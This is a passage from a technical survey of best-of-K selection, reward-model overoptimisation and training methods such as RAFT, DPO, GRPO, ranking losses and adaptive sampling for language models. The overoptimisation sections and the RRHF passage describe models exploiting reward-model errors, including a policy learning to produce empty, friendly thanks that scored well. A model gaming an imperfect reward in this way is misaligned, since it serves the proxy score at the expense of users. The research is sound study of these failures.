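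Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however many samples one draws, but the formula gives 2.50 at K = 32. The chance that the selected output beats a new one, counting ties as half a win, can't exceed 75%. They also found that the formula was very inaccurate at around 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?". On prompts like this, most extra queries score an answer that the oracle has already scored.

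Best-of-K uses its KL divergence efficiently. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that with normal rewards, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 · KL). Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 2.50, which limits the gain to 2.23σ, and it reaches 2.07σ, or 93% of that limit. Its returns diminish because very good outputs are rare.

Best-of-n uses queries less efficiently than sampling one output at a time until one passes a threshold, a method Beirami and colleagues compare it with. If one output in eight passes, the threshold method takes eight scores on average, the same number as best-of-8. Its accepted output beats a fresh sample from the original model 93.8% of the time, compared with 88.9% for best-of-8, and for normally distributed rewards it averages 1.65σ above the mean instead of 1.42σ. Its KL divergence from the original model is also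 higher, at 2.08 instead of 1.20, and the developer has to know in advance what score puts an output in the top eighth for each prompt.

### RAFT with 8, 16 and 32 candidates

Dong and colleagues ran RAFT at temperature 0.85 with K = 8, 16 and 32 candidates per prompt, starting from a policy with a test reward of 0.772. The final rewards were 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329. RAFT's total gain was only 11% higher at K = 32 than at K = 8, while the gain from a single selection in the table of normal rewards is 45% higher.

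The two improvements, 0.07 and 0.08, don't shrink as the normal table predicts. They are small and have no error bars, so these runs can't confirm or refute the exact curve.

In the same paper, most of the benefit of a larger K disappeared during training. At temperature 1.0, the starting policy's winners averaged 2.48 with K = 8 and 3.43 with K = 32, a difference of 0.95. After training, the two policies scored 2.143 and 2.294, a difference of only 0.15. Both scores were below the average for the starting policy's winners, even with K = 8. The policy's ability to imitate its winners, rather than the winners' quality, seems to have limited these runs.

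Lowering the temperature had a similar effect without extra queries. With K = 8, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the starting policy's winners from 2.48 to 3.41, almost as much as quadrupling the number of candidates. But the final reward rose only from 2.143 to 2.198, and the trained model's answers became less varied.

### Dividing 65,536 scores

In one round with K = 32 candidates per prompt, Dong and colleagues used 65,536 scores on 2,048 prompts. The same number of scores would cover 8,192 prompts with eight candidates each. A developer could also keep 32 candidates per prompt but train on the best four instead of the best one.

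| Division of 65,536 scores | Training examples | Average kept output, in σ above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 prompts, best of 32 | 2,048 | 2.07 |
| 2,048 prompts, best four of 32 | 8,192 | 1.58 |
| 8,192 prompts, best of 8 | 8,192 | 1.42 |

All three rows generate the same number of outputs. The formulas give the quality of the kept outputs, if rewards are normally distributed, and the KL divergence of their distribution from the policy. That divergence is 2.50 for the first row and 1.20 for the third. The kept outputs in the third row are about two-thirds as far above the average reward as those in the first, but there are four times as many, from four times as many prompts.

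The formulas don't determine which policy would be best after training. That depends on how many examples the model needs before it can imitate the winners, how well it generalizes to new prompts, and how many prompts are available. Dong and colleagues had 82,147 prompts, so a round with 8,192 would have used about a tenth of them. We can't tell from their experiment which policy is best, because every round used 2,048 prompts and a larger K always meant more scores.

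A fourth option is to spend the scores on four rounds of best-of-8, with 2,048 prompts in each. If the policy copied its winners perfectly in every round, the result would equal best-of-4,096, about 3.6σ above the original mean. Even after 15 to 18 rounds, RAFT's runs with K = 8 didn't match the first round's winners, so perfect copying is a poor guide to what the extra rounds would achieve.

### When more samples make the output worse

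So far we have assumed that the oracle's score equals the output's true quality. Suppose instead that the score is the true quality plus an error. Selecting the highest-scoring output then favours both high quality and errors that raise the score.

Independent random errors in the score reduce the gain from extra samples but don't reverse it. If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half of the improvement in the score is improvement in quality. Picking the best of 8 samples then raises quality by 1.01 on average, and picking the best of 32 raises it by 1.46. Quality falls with more samples only if the errors are larger or more common among the highest-scoring ones.

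For example, suppose an oracle ranks ordinary outputs perfectly, but one output in 1,000 contains a trick that always gets the top score, even though that output's true quality is 3σ below average.

| K | Chance that a trick output is among the candidates | Average true quality of the winner, in σ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 1.9 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.0 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.7 |

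This oracle is correct on 99.9% of outputs. A check of 100 random samples would find no errors 90% of the time, yet using the oracle to pick the best of 1,000 outputs gives a worse result than taking a single output without it.

The first careful measurements of this effect came from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated oracle. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs with the smaller models and measured the result with the large one. For best-of-K, the true reward followed the curve

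R = d(a − b·d),  with d = √KL

where a and b depend on the reward model. The reward rises, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. They chose this formula from data up to K = 1,000 and then tested its prediction with 60,000 samples per prompt.

The curve is quite flat near its peak. If the peak came at K = 1,000, best-of-32 would achieve 88% of the maximum gain, and increasing K to 60,000 would lose only 9% of it. In that case, taking too many samples would mainly waste queries and do little damage to quality.

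Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the oracle's choices little better than chance. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the kind of independent noise described above can't explain the fall, so the reward models must have had other errors.

### Theory since 2022

Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived limits on what best-of-K can achieve with an imperfect reward model. They measure the shortfall in true reward compared with some better policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

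C/K + ε√K

C measures how much the better policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. It is 10 for a policy that keeps only the best tenth of the reference model's outputs. ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs.

The first term falls with K because more samples are more likely to include a good output. The second rises because best-of-K can make an output up to K times as likely, so errors on rare outputs can matter much more. With C = 10, the sum is lowest when K is about 160 for ε = 0.01 and about 34 for ε = 0.1. The omitted constants would change these numbers, so they only show that the best K is smaller when the oracle is less accurate.

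Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to ε√K, apart from logarithmic factors. In experiments on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-K accuracy rose and then fell as K increased, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers stayed high.

The InferenceTimePessimism method scores a batch of outputs to set a cutoff, then draws new outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A very high score therefore improves an output's chances without guaranteeing that it will be selected. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so adding samples can't push performance below a guaranteed level. In the reported experiments, accuracy didn't decline as the number of samples grew. But the developer has to tune the setting, and the method may have to score two batches instead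 of one.

Aouad and colleagues connect over-optimisation to the number of oracle queries behind the reward model. If M comparisons went into training it, they show that the gain from any policy is at most

σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the reference model stops helping once the KL divergence exceeds the second term, which depends on the data. Because the KL divergence of best-of-K grows roughly as log K, a developer who wants to make use of twice as many candidates needs at least about twice as many comparisons.

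Extra comparisons also have diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the data limit by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated oracle, using 1,000 prompts, 600 responses to each and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their theory assumes pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover selective querying, which uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

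### Why ranking does not remove bias

One argument for ranking is that it ignores the arbitrary scale of a reward model's scores. When Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models after the experiments, the best-of-K results did not change.

A biased oracle, however, changes how the samples rank. Suppose that half of a model's answers use bullet points, that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to formatting, and that the oracle adds one point for bullets. Bullet points then appear in 81% of best-of-8 winners and 90% of best-of-32 winners. Doubling all the scores, including the bonus, doesn't change those shares. Training on the winners makes bullet points more common among the next round's candidates.

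Ranking within a prompt doesn't help either, because the bullet-point bonus raises only some of the prompt's candidates.

In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used several reward models to pick the best. With BLIP-2 as the reward model, the chosen images got worse as the number of candidates grew. Other reward models generally did better, but with more candidates, some of their choices showed only part of an object or looked less realistic. These findings come from example images rather than a measured curve.

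Kim and colleagues also compared each reward model's rankings with the judgments of three people, who were asked whether each image matched its prompt. For prompts that specified a number of objects, such as "three deer", BLIP-2 scored a matching image above a non-matching one only 56.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. PickScore, a model trained on human choices between images, did so 73.1% of the time.

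Their remedy adjusts each image's score before ranking. It compares the score for the requested prompt with the scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "two deer" or "four deer", and lowers it if the image fits those almost as well. They also averaged the scores of two reward models and, in some tests, penalised disagreement between them. When people compared the selected images with those chosen by PickScore or by ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences, they judged the new method's images the better match to the prompt two to three times as often as the alternatives. The method needed several reward-model scores for every image, but no additional human judgements during selection.

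## Learning from the whole ranking or from pairs instead of the winner alone

Best-of-K training scores K outputs, trains on the best one, and ignores the other K − 1. The scores of those other outputs show which answers the policy should produce less often and how close they came to the best one. A developer can use that information by changing the loss, without making more queries.

### One prompt, four scored candidates

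Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article, and a reward model scores candidates A, B, C and D at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.0.

Winner-only training, as in RAFT, makes A more likely by minimising −log π(A|x).

DPO needs a preference pair. A common choice is to pair the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, here A with D, so B and C have no effect on the loss. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles A's probability and halves D's, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.626.

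GRPO uses all four candidates. The advantage of candidate i is

advᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K)

The mean here is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.324. Every token of a candidate gets that candidate's advantage, and training maximises the average over tokens of

min( s · adv, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · adv )

where s is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the candidate was sampled. This is PPO's clipping rule, and ε is often 0.2.

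| Candidate | Score | Winner only | Best-worst DPO pair | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | raise | raise relative to D | +1.23 |
| B | 0.6 | ignore | ignore | +0.31 |
| C | 0.5 | ignore | ignore | 0 |
| D | 0.0 | ignore | lower relative to A | −1.54 |

Unlike the other two methods, GRPO responds to the size of the scores. If D had scored −10, the advantages would be 0.63, 0.56, 0.54 and −1.73, and training would hardly distinguish between the three good summaries. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, even though differences that small are probably noise. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that dividing by a very small standard deviation inflated the updates and that subtracting only the mean kept training more stable. When rewards varied more, training worked about equally well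 with or without the division.

### Ranking losses over all candidates

A ranking loss penalises the policy for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the policy's own measure of a candidate is p, its average log-probability per token. The loss is

Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ) − log π(y_best|x)

where the sum covers all pairs in which candidate i scored lower than candidate j. Suppose the policy gives A, B, C and D values of −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0. B is then 0.3 above A, D is 0.2 above A, and D is 0.5 above C, so the sum is 1.0. The other three pairs are already in the right order and add nothing. The last term is the winner-only loss.

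Yuan and colleagues used RRHF to train Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on six candidates per prompt, four from the model and two from a public dataset of human preferences. Its average reward rose from −1.18 to −1.03, matching PPO. In 100 comparisons, human judges preferred RRHF 27 times and PPO 25 times, and called the rest ties. Training only on the best candidate, without the ranking term, raised the reward to −1.14, so the ranking term accounted for about 0.11 of the 0.15 improvement. Three repeats of a similar run differed by at most 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.11 difference.

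These runs used candidates sampled before training. When Yuan and colleagues instead sampled from the policy as it trained, the reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to produce friendly, empty thanks. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86 and restored readable answers.

RRHF ignores how far apart the scores are. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, point out that most preference losses treat scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. They borrowed several losses from research on ordering search results and applied them to the reward implied by DPO, sᵢ = β · log(π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x)). The simplest adds up a DPO loss for every pair in which i scored higher than j:

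Σ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

With two candidates, this is ordinary DPO. Another loss, list-MLE, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best candidate from all K, then the next best from those left, and so on. With the candidates numbered from best to worst, it is

−Σₖ log( exp(sₖ) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(sⱼ) )

The loss they recommend, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's term in the first formula by a weight:

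|2^ψᵢ − 2^ψⱼ| · |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|

Here ψ is the candidate's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is its position in the policy's current ranking. If the policy ranks the four summaries B, A, C, D, the pair A and B gets 4.5 times the weight of the pair C and D, even though the scores of C and D are further apart, because mistakes near the top of the list count for more.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters on eight candidates per prompt. An AI judge compared the results with reference texts from the datasets.

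| Loss | Summaries: wins against reference | Dialogue: wins against reference |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| list-MLE | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Fitting the complete order with list-MLE was no better than fitting pairs, so LiPO-λ's gain came from weighting the pairs. Human raters saw one output from each method and chose LiPO-λ's summary 40% of the time, against 19% for equally weighted pairs and 16% for list-MLE. For dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. Most of the loss functions gave better results with more than two candidates per list, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists got longer.

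### Best-against-worst pairs and fresh samples

A single best-worst pair uses much less of the ranking, but it can be enough if the candidates come from a recent version of the policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO. For open-ended requests, they paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. For maths problems, they paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. They skipped roughly half the problems in a batch because the answers were all right or all wrong and so gave no pair.

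| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all candidates sampled before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Updating the sampling model only every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on Math500. The age of the samples mattered more than whether the loss used two candidates or the whole group. GRPO did worse on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, but on Arena-Hard, a similar test, it beat online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o was the judge.

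### RAFT and GRPO with the same verifier

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much GRPO gains from the outputs that RAFT discards. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using prompts from a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. Every online method used the same kind of verifier, a program that gives a sample a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, and RAFT and GRPO each sampled four answers per prompt, so each method needed 4,096 scores per iteration. Because many answers tie for the highest reward, this version of RAFT keeps all the correct answers to a prompt instead of a single winner.

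The developer uses each batch of answers for more than one update, so the later updates train on samples from a slightly outdated policy. Xiong and colleagues created RAFT++ to correct for this. It uses the clipped GRPO formula above, but with an advantage of 1 for the highest-scoring answers and 0 for the rest.

Each method was tuned separately and tested on three sets of maths problems, with 16 answers generated for every problem. The table gives the average accuracy. Reinforce is a simpler method related to PPO, and Reinforce-Rej is a variant of Reinforce that drops any prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

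| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one. The results have no error bars, so the order of the top three is uncertain. On the Qwen model, correcting for outdated samples improved RAFT by 3.8 points, far more than the remaining gap to GRPO. When the correction used probability ratios without clipping, RAFT did worse than with no correction.

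Iterative DPO was the least accurate of the trained models, but this probably isn't a general weakness of preference pairs, since Lanchantin and colleagues later used online DPO to match GRPO on maths.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster than GRPO's. RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, which concentrates probability on solutions the policy already finds, so the policy soon stops trying others. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which leaves more probability for alternatives.

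Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% on the LLaMA model. A token with a probability of 1% could then rise to 1.28% in one round instead of 1.2%, which helps rare tokens become more common. Entropy stayed steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

### Why GRPO beats plain Reinforce

In this experiment, Reinforce multiplies each answer's update by its reward. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce makes all four less likely, even though there is no better answer among them to make more likely. GRPO's advantages for that problem are all zero.

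To find out which part of GRPO matters, Xiong and colleagues added its features to Reinforce one at a time, using the LLaMA model:

- Dropping prompts with only wrong answers gave by far the largest gain in reward.
- Dropping prompts with only correct answers helped little.
- Dropping both kinds, which is Reinforce-Rej, gave a slightly higher reward and steadier entropy.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added almost nothing.
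- Subtracting the mean reward, without dropping any prompts, didn't improve the reward and moved the policy further from its starting point.

They conclude that GRPO's edge comes mainly from its implicit removal of prompts with only wrong answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a small effect because four rewards of 1 or −1 that aren't all the same have a standard deviation of either 1 or 0.87, so the division changes an advantage by at most 15%. That makes the last result on the list puzzling. Subtracting the mean also gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero, so this variant should behave almost like GRPO. Xiong and colleagues take its poor result as a sign of instability, but they don't explain why GRPO isn't unstable too.

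Dropping a prompt differs from giving it zero advantage. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) explains that the update is then averaged over only the informative prompts, and that the KL and entropy terms no longer act on answers the policy can't learn from. In its tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on hard problems, filtering reduced instability but didn't eliminate it.

The choice of normalisation also mattered little in larger experiments. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all gave similar results. Their final recipe, which they tested in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, drops prompts whose answers all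 receive the same reward.

Dropping these prompts doesn't recover the queries already used on them. If the policy answers a problem correctly 90% of the time, all four answers in a group will get the same reward in 66% of cases. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on training at the scale of hundreds of billions of parameters, describes ways to prevent such groups instead of discarding them. Widening the range of answers the policy explored reduced their share by 17%, and after further changes about 5% of groups still had identical rewards. Another option is to draw more samples for some prompts than for others.

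### Where training on successes falls behind

Two studies from 2026 found much larger gaps between GRPO and training on correct answers alone (rejection sampling). In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty. Each method used 19,200 scores. Rejection sampling drew all its answers from the original model, 192 per problem, while GRPO sampled from the current policy at each of 300 steps. Accuracy on new problems was 67.3% before training, 69.6% after rejection sampling and 78.8% after GRPO. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems, which had supplied only 595 of rejection sampling's 7,961 correct answers.

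Resampling from the improved policy in three rounds recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap on a subset of 73 problems. This fits the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose version of RAFT drew new answers in every iteration and used thousands of times as many problems.

Rejection sampling did no better when trained only on the 73 problems where the original model had got some but not all of eight answers right. This is consistent with the explanation that GRPO gains by ignoring all-wrong prompts, because rejection sampling never trains on wrong answers. The filter removed seven easy problems and 20 hard ones, and with them some rare correct answers to the hardest problems.

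GRPO used its scores less efficiently as the model improved, because a group whose rewards are all identical provides no training signal. On the mixed problems, 26% to 29% of its groups of eight had identical rewards in the first 25 steps, and 61% to 70% did in the last 25.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to find the one correct program in a list of two to five. Their version of RAFT sampled from the current policy, as GRPO did, but GRPO's accuracy was about 12.6 points higher at every size. In the larger models, RAFT's reward stopped rising or fell. One likely reason is that a random choice is right 32% of the time on this task, and RAFT reinforces the reasoning behind every lucky guess, while in GRPO the updates from lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel out.

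Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested DPO on pairs collected before training. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 23.3 points below GRPO and often failed to give a readable answer. At 14 billion, it was only 6.7 points behind, at about a fifth of the cost. For the largest model, training on pairs that included an old policy's wrong answers therefore worked better than training on fresh samples with the wrong answers removed.

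### Ranking when the oracle only compares

All these methods assume the developer has a score for every candidate. If the oracle can only choose between two outputs, the number of queries depends on how much of the ranking the training method needs.

Comparing all pairs of K candidates takes K(K − 1)/2 queries. Sorting them takes about K · log₂ K, for example with merge sort, which repeatedly combines short ranked lists into longer ones. Finding only the best and worst takes fewer. The candidates are first compared two by two, then one knockout tournament among the winners finds the best and another among the losers finds the worst.

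| K | All pairs | Merge sort, at most | Best and worst only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 | 10 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 | 22 |
| 32 | 496 | 129 | 46 |

Methods that use fewer comparisons are more sensitive to mistakes. A sort infers most of the order from a few answers, so one wrong answer can misplace several candidates. When all pairs are compared, each candidate takes part in K − 1 comparisons, and random errors partly average out. *LiPO* uses all pairs and lists the quadratic growth in comparisons as a limitation. Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to choose which pairs to ask about before anyone labels them.

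*RankBuffer* (2026) saves queries by keeping earlier answers. For each prompt, it stores a short list of ranked answers, called anchors, and handles eight new answers as follows:

1. An AI judge reads all the anchors and one new answer, and says where in the list it belongs. This takes one call per answer, and the calls can run at the same time.
2. If several new answers fall between the same two anchors, the judge ranks them in one further call.
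3. The answer ranked q-th from the bottom, counting from zero, gets a reward of −1 + 2q/(K − 1), and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages.
4. The list gains new anchors where answers fall beyond either end or crowd into one gap, and loses inner anchors that have had no new answers near them for three passes through the data.

The lists began with four anchors from a public dataset of ranked answers and grew to about 7.5 on average.

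Evenly spaced rewards discard the size of the differences. Summaries A to D would get 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, so B and C would be as far apart as A and B. Evenly spaced rewards also guarantee that every prompt produces an update. This helps when a judge gives eight decent answers the same mark, but it removes GRPO's protection against prompts on which every answer is bad.

The experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 open-ended prompts for four passes, with a 30-billion-parameter model as judge. The table compares RankBuffer with GRPO with separate scores; RRC-SCR, which judges all pairs; and ArenaRL, a knockout tournament that judges each match in both orders. The last column averages four benchmarks.

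| Source of rewards | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 31,374 | 25.0 million | 53.1 |
| All pairs | 104,028 | 200.8 million | 57.7 |
| Knockout tournament | 101,388 | 154.9 million | 57.5 |
| RankBuffer | 36,861 | 88.8 million | 57.3 |
| RankBuffer, fixed anchors from the policy's own first answers | 28,108 | 60.7 million | 56.5 |

RankBuffer used 65% fewer calls and 56% fewer tokens than judging all pairs, and its result was 0.4 points lower. It still used 3.5 times as many tokens as scoring each answer separately, because the judge had to process the anchors again for each new answer. Skipping the second ranking step cut token use by 16.5% but lowered the result to 54.3. The same model served as judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the advantage over separate scoring may be specific to that judge.

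The savings also depend on a judge that can read several anchors at once and on prompts that come up repeatedly. A rater who can only compare two answers would need three comparisons to place one answer among seven anchors by binary search. Placing eight answers would take 24 comparisons, plus any needed to rank answers that fall in the same gap between anchors, while merge sort would rank all eight from scratch with at most 17.

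## Spending more samples on some prompts than on others

Ranking methods usually draw the same number of candidates, K, for every prompt. With K = 4, all four candidates are wrong 6% of the time on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and 81% of the time on one that it solves 5% of the time. The developer pays to score every candidate, whether or not the policy learns from the scores. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several methods that vary K, skip some prompts or stop sampling early. Some of these methods save generation and oracle queries, while others save only gradient computation, the work of calculating how to change the model's weights.

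### When a scored group carries no signal

With a right-or-wrong checker, RAFT needs at least one correct answer in a group, and GRPO needs both right and wrong ones. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p (the pass rate), a group of K answers contains both kinds with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

| Pass rate | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
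| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 32 raises the chance of a mixed group only a little for a prompt in the first row, but quadruples it for a prompt in the third.

Many prompts that a model fails on every sample at a small K can be solved with more samples. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a set of training problems. The model solved 26.5% of them in a single attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

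Judges that give graded scores can also fail to separate the answers. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, GRPO ranks them as the test alone would. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this problem by the share of answer pairs with tied rewards and by the share of groups in which every reward is the same. These shares can differ a lot. If a judge gives seven of eight answers the same score, 75% of the pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the group.

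### GVM-RAFT: more samples where the gradient is noisy

A uniform K also fills RAFT's training set with easy prompts. Eight candidates yield about seven correct answers at a pass rate of 90%, and fewer than one at 10%. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, propose GVM-RAFT, which divides N samples between prompts so that the luck of the draw affects the update as little as possible. Prompt i gets

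nᵢ = N · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ,  with wᵢ = Gᵢ / √(pᵢ + α/pᵢ^(β−1))

The acceptance rate pᵢ is the share of answers to prompt i that the checker marks correct. Gᵢ is the average size of the gradient from a correct answer, which measures how strongly one such answer would change the model. The constants α and β limit how many samples go to prompts that are almost impossible to answer correctly. Yao and colleagues set α to 0.001 and β to 2.

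The formula comes from an upper bound on the variance of the gradient, Σ Gᵢ²/(pᵢnᵢ), in which pᵢnᵢ is the expected number of correct answers. One more sample for prompt i lowers its term by about Gᵢ²/(pᵢnᵢ²). The best division of samples makes this reduction equal for every prompt, so nᵢ is proportional to Gᵢ/√pᵢ. Yao and colleagues added the term with α because some prompts are far too hard for the model, or have a wrong recorded answer, and would otherwise receive most of the samples.

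Suppose two prompts with acceptance rates of 0.5 and 0.05 and gradients of the same size share 16 samples. Their weights are 1.41 and 3.78, so the easier prompt gets about 4 samples and the harder one about 12. Compared with 8 each, this lowers the variance bound by 21% and raises the chance of at least one correct answer to the harder prompt from 34% to 46%. If the harder prompt's gradient were twice as large, it would get 13 or 14 samples. For a fixed gradient size, the weight peaks at an acceptance rate of about 3%, and a prompt that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts gets fewer samples than one it solves half the time.

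The developer doesn't know p or G in advance, so GVM-RAFT estimates them from a pilot of 8 to 32 answers per prompt and repeats the pilot about every ten updates. The experiments applied this allocation to GRPO and to RAFT++, the version of RAFT with clipped updates. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
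| None | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| RAFT++ | 36.4% | 49.1% |
| RAFT++ with GVM | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| GRPO with GVM | 40.4% | 49.9% |

The smaller model gained two to three points, and the larger one gained less than one. (The paper gives an average of 39.6% for GVM with RAFT++ on the smaller model, but the five scores average 39.8%.)

Yao and colleagues also report that training converged two to four times faster. With a pilot of 8 answers and an average of 8 training samples per prompt, GVM-RAFT++ needed about half as many updates as RAFT++ with K = 8. With 32 of each, it needed about a quarter as many as RAFT++ with K = 32. But the pilot doubles the number of answers to generate and check for each prompt, so the first setting saves no queries and the second saves about half.

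A small pilot also tends to miss the prompts that need the most samples. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5%, eight pilot answers will all be wrong 66% of the time. The estimated acceptance rate is then zero, so the formula allocates no samples to that prompt.

### Reinforce-Ada: sampling until there is something to learn

Xiong, Ye and colleagues, who include several of GVM-RAFT's authors, raise this objection themselves. They propose two methods that don't need a separate pilot.

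Both start by changing the objective. Ordinary training maximises the average pass rate p, so raising one prompt from 5% to 10% counts a tenth as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. If the objective is the average of log p instead, the two improvements count equally. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so a prompt with a 5% pass rate gets ten times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate.

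A developer can give harder prompts more weight by sampling each prompt until the first correct answer. This takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 2 for the easier prompt and 20 for the harder one, so it produces the right allocation without an estimate of p. Drawing four answers to every prompt and multiplying each gradient by 1/p fails for hard prompts, because a group with no correct answers has a gradient of zero, which stays zero at any weight.

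The sequential version, Reinforce-Ada-Seq, works in rounds:

1. Draw several answers to every active prompt and check them.
2. Retire a prompt once it has enough correct answers or, in the "balanced" variant, enough correct and enough wrong ones.
3. Continue with the remaining prompts up to a limit, which was 32 answers per prompt in the experiments.
4. Train on four answers per prompt, two right and two wrong where possible, but use all the answers to calculate the pass rate.

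Choosing four answers removes the extra weight that hard prompts got from extra sampling, so the method multiplies their gradients by 1/p at the end. This is safer than it would be with a group of four, because p is estimated from more answers.

The second version, Reinforce-Ada-Est, predicts each pass rate from earlier results. It can use a small network for this or keep a running count for each prompt. Whenever a prompt comes up again, the method multiplies its old counts by a discount factor, adds the new results, and calculates

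p̂ = (correct answers + a) / (all answers + a + b)

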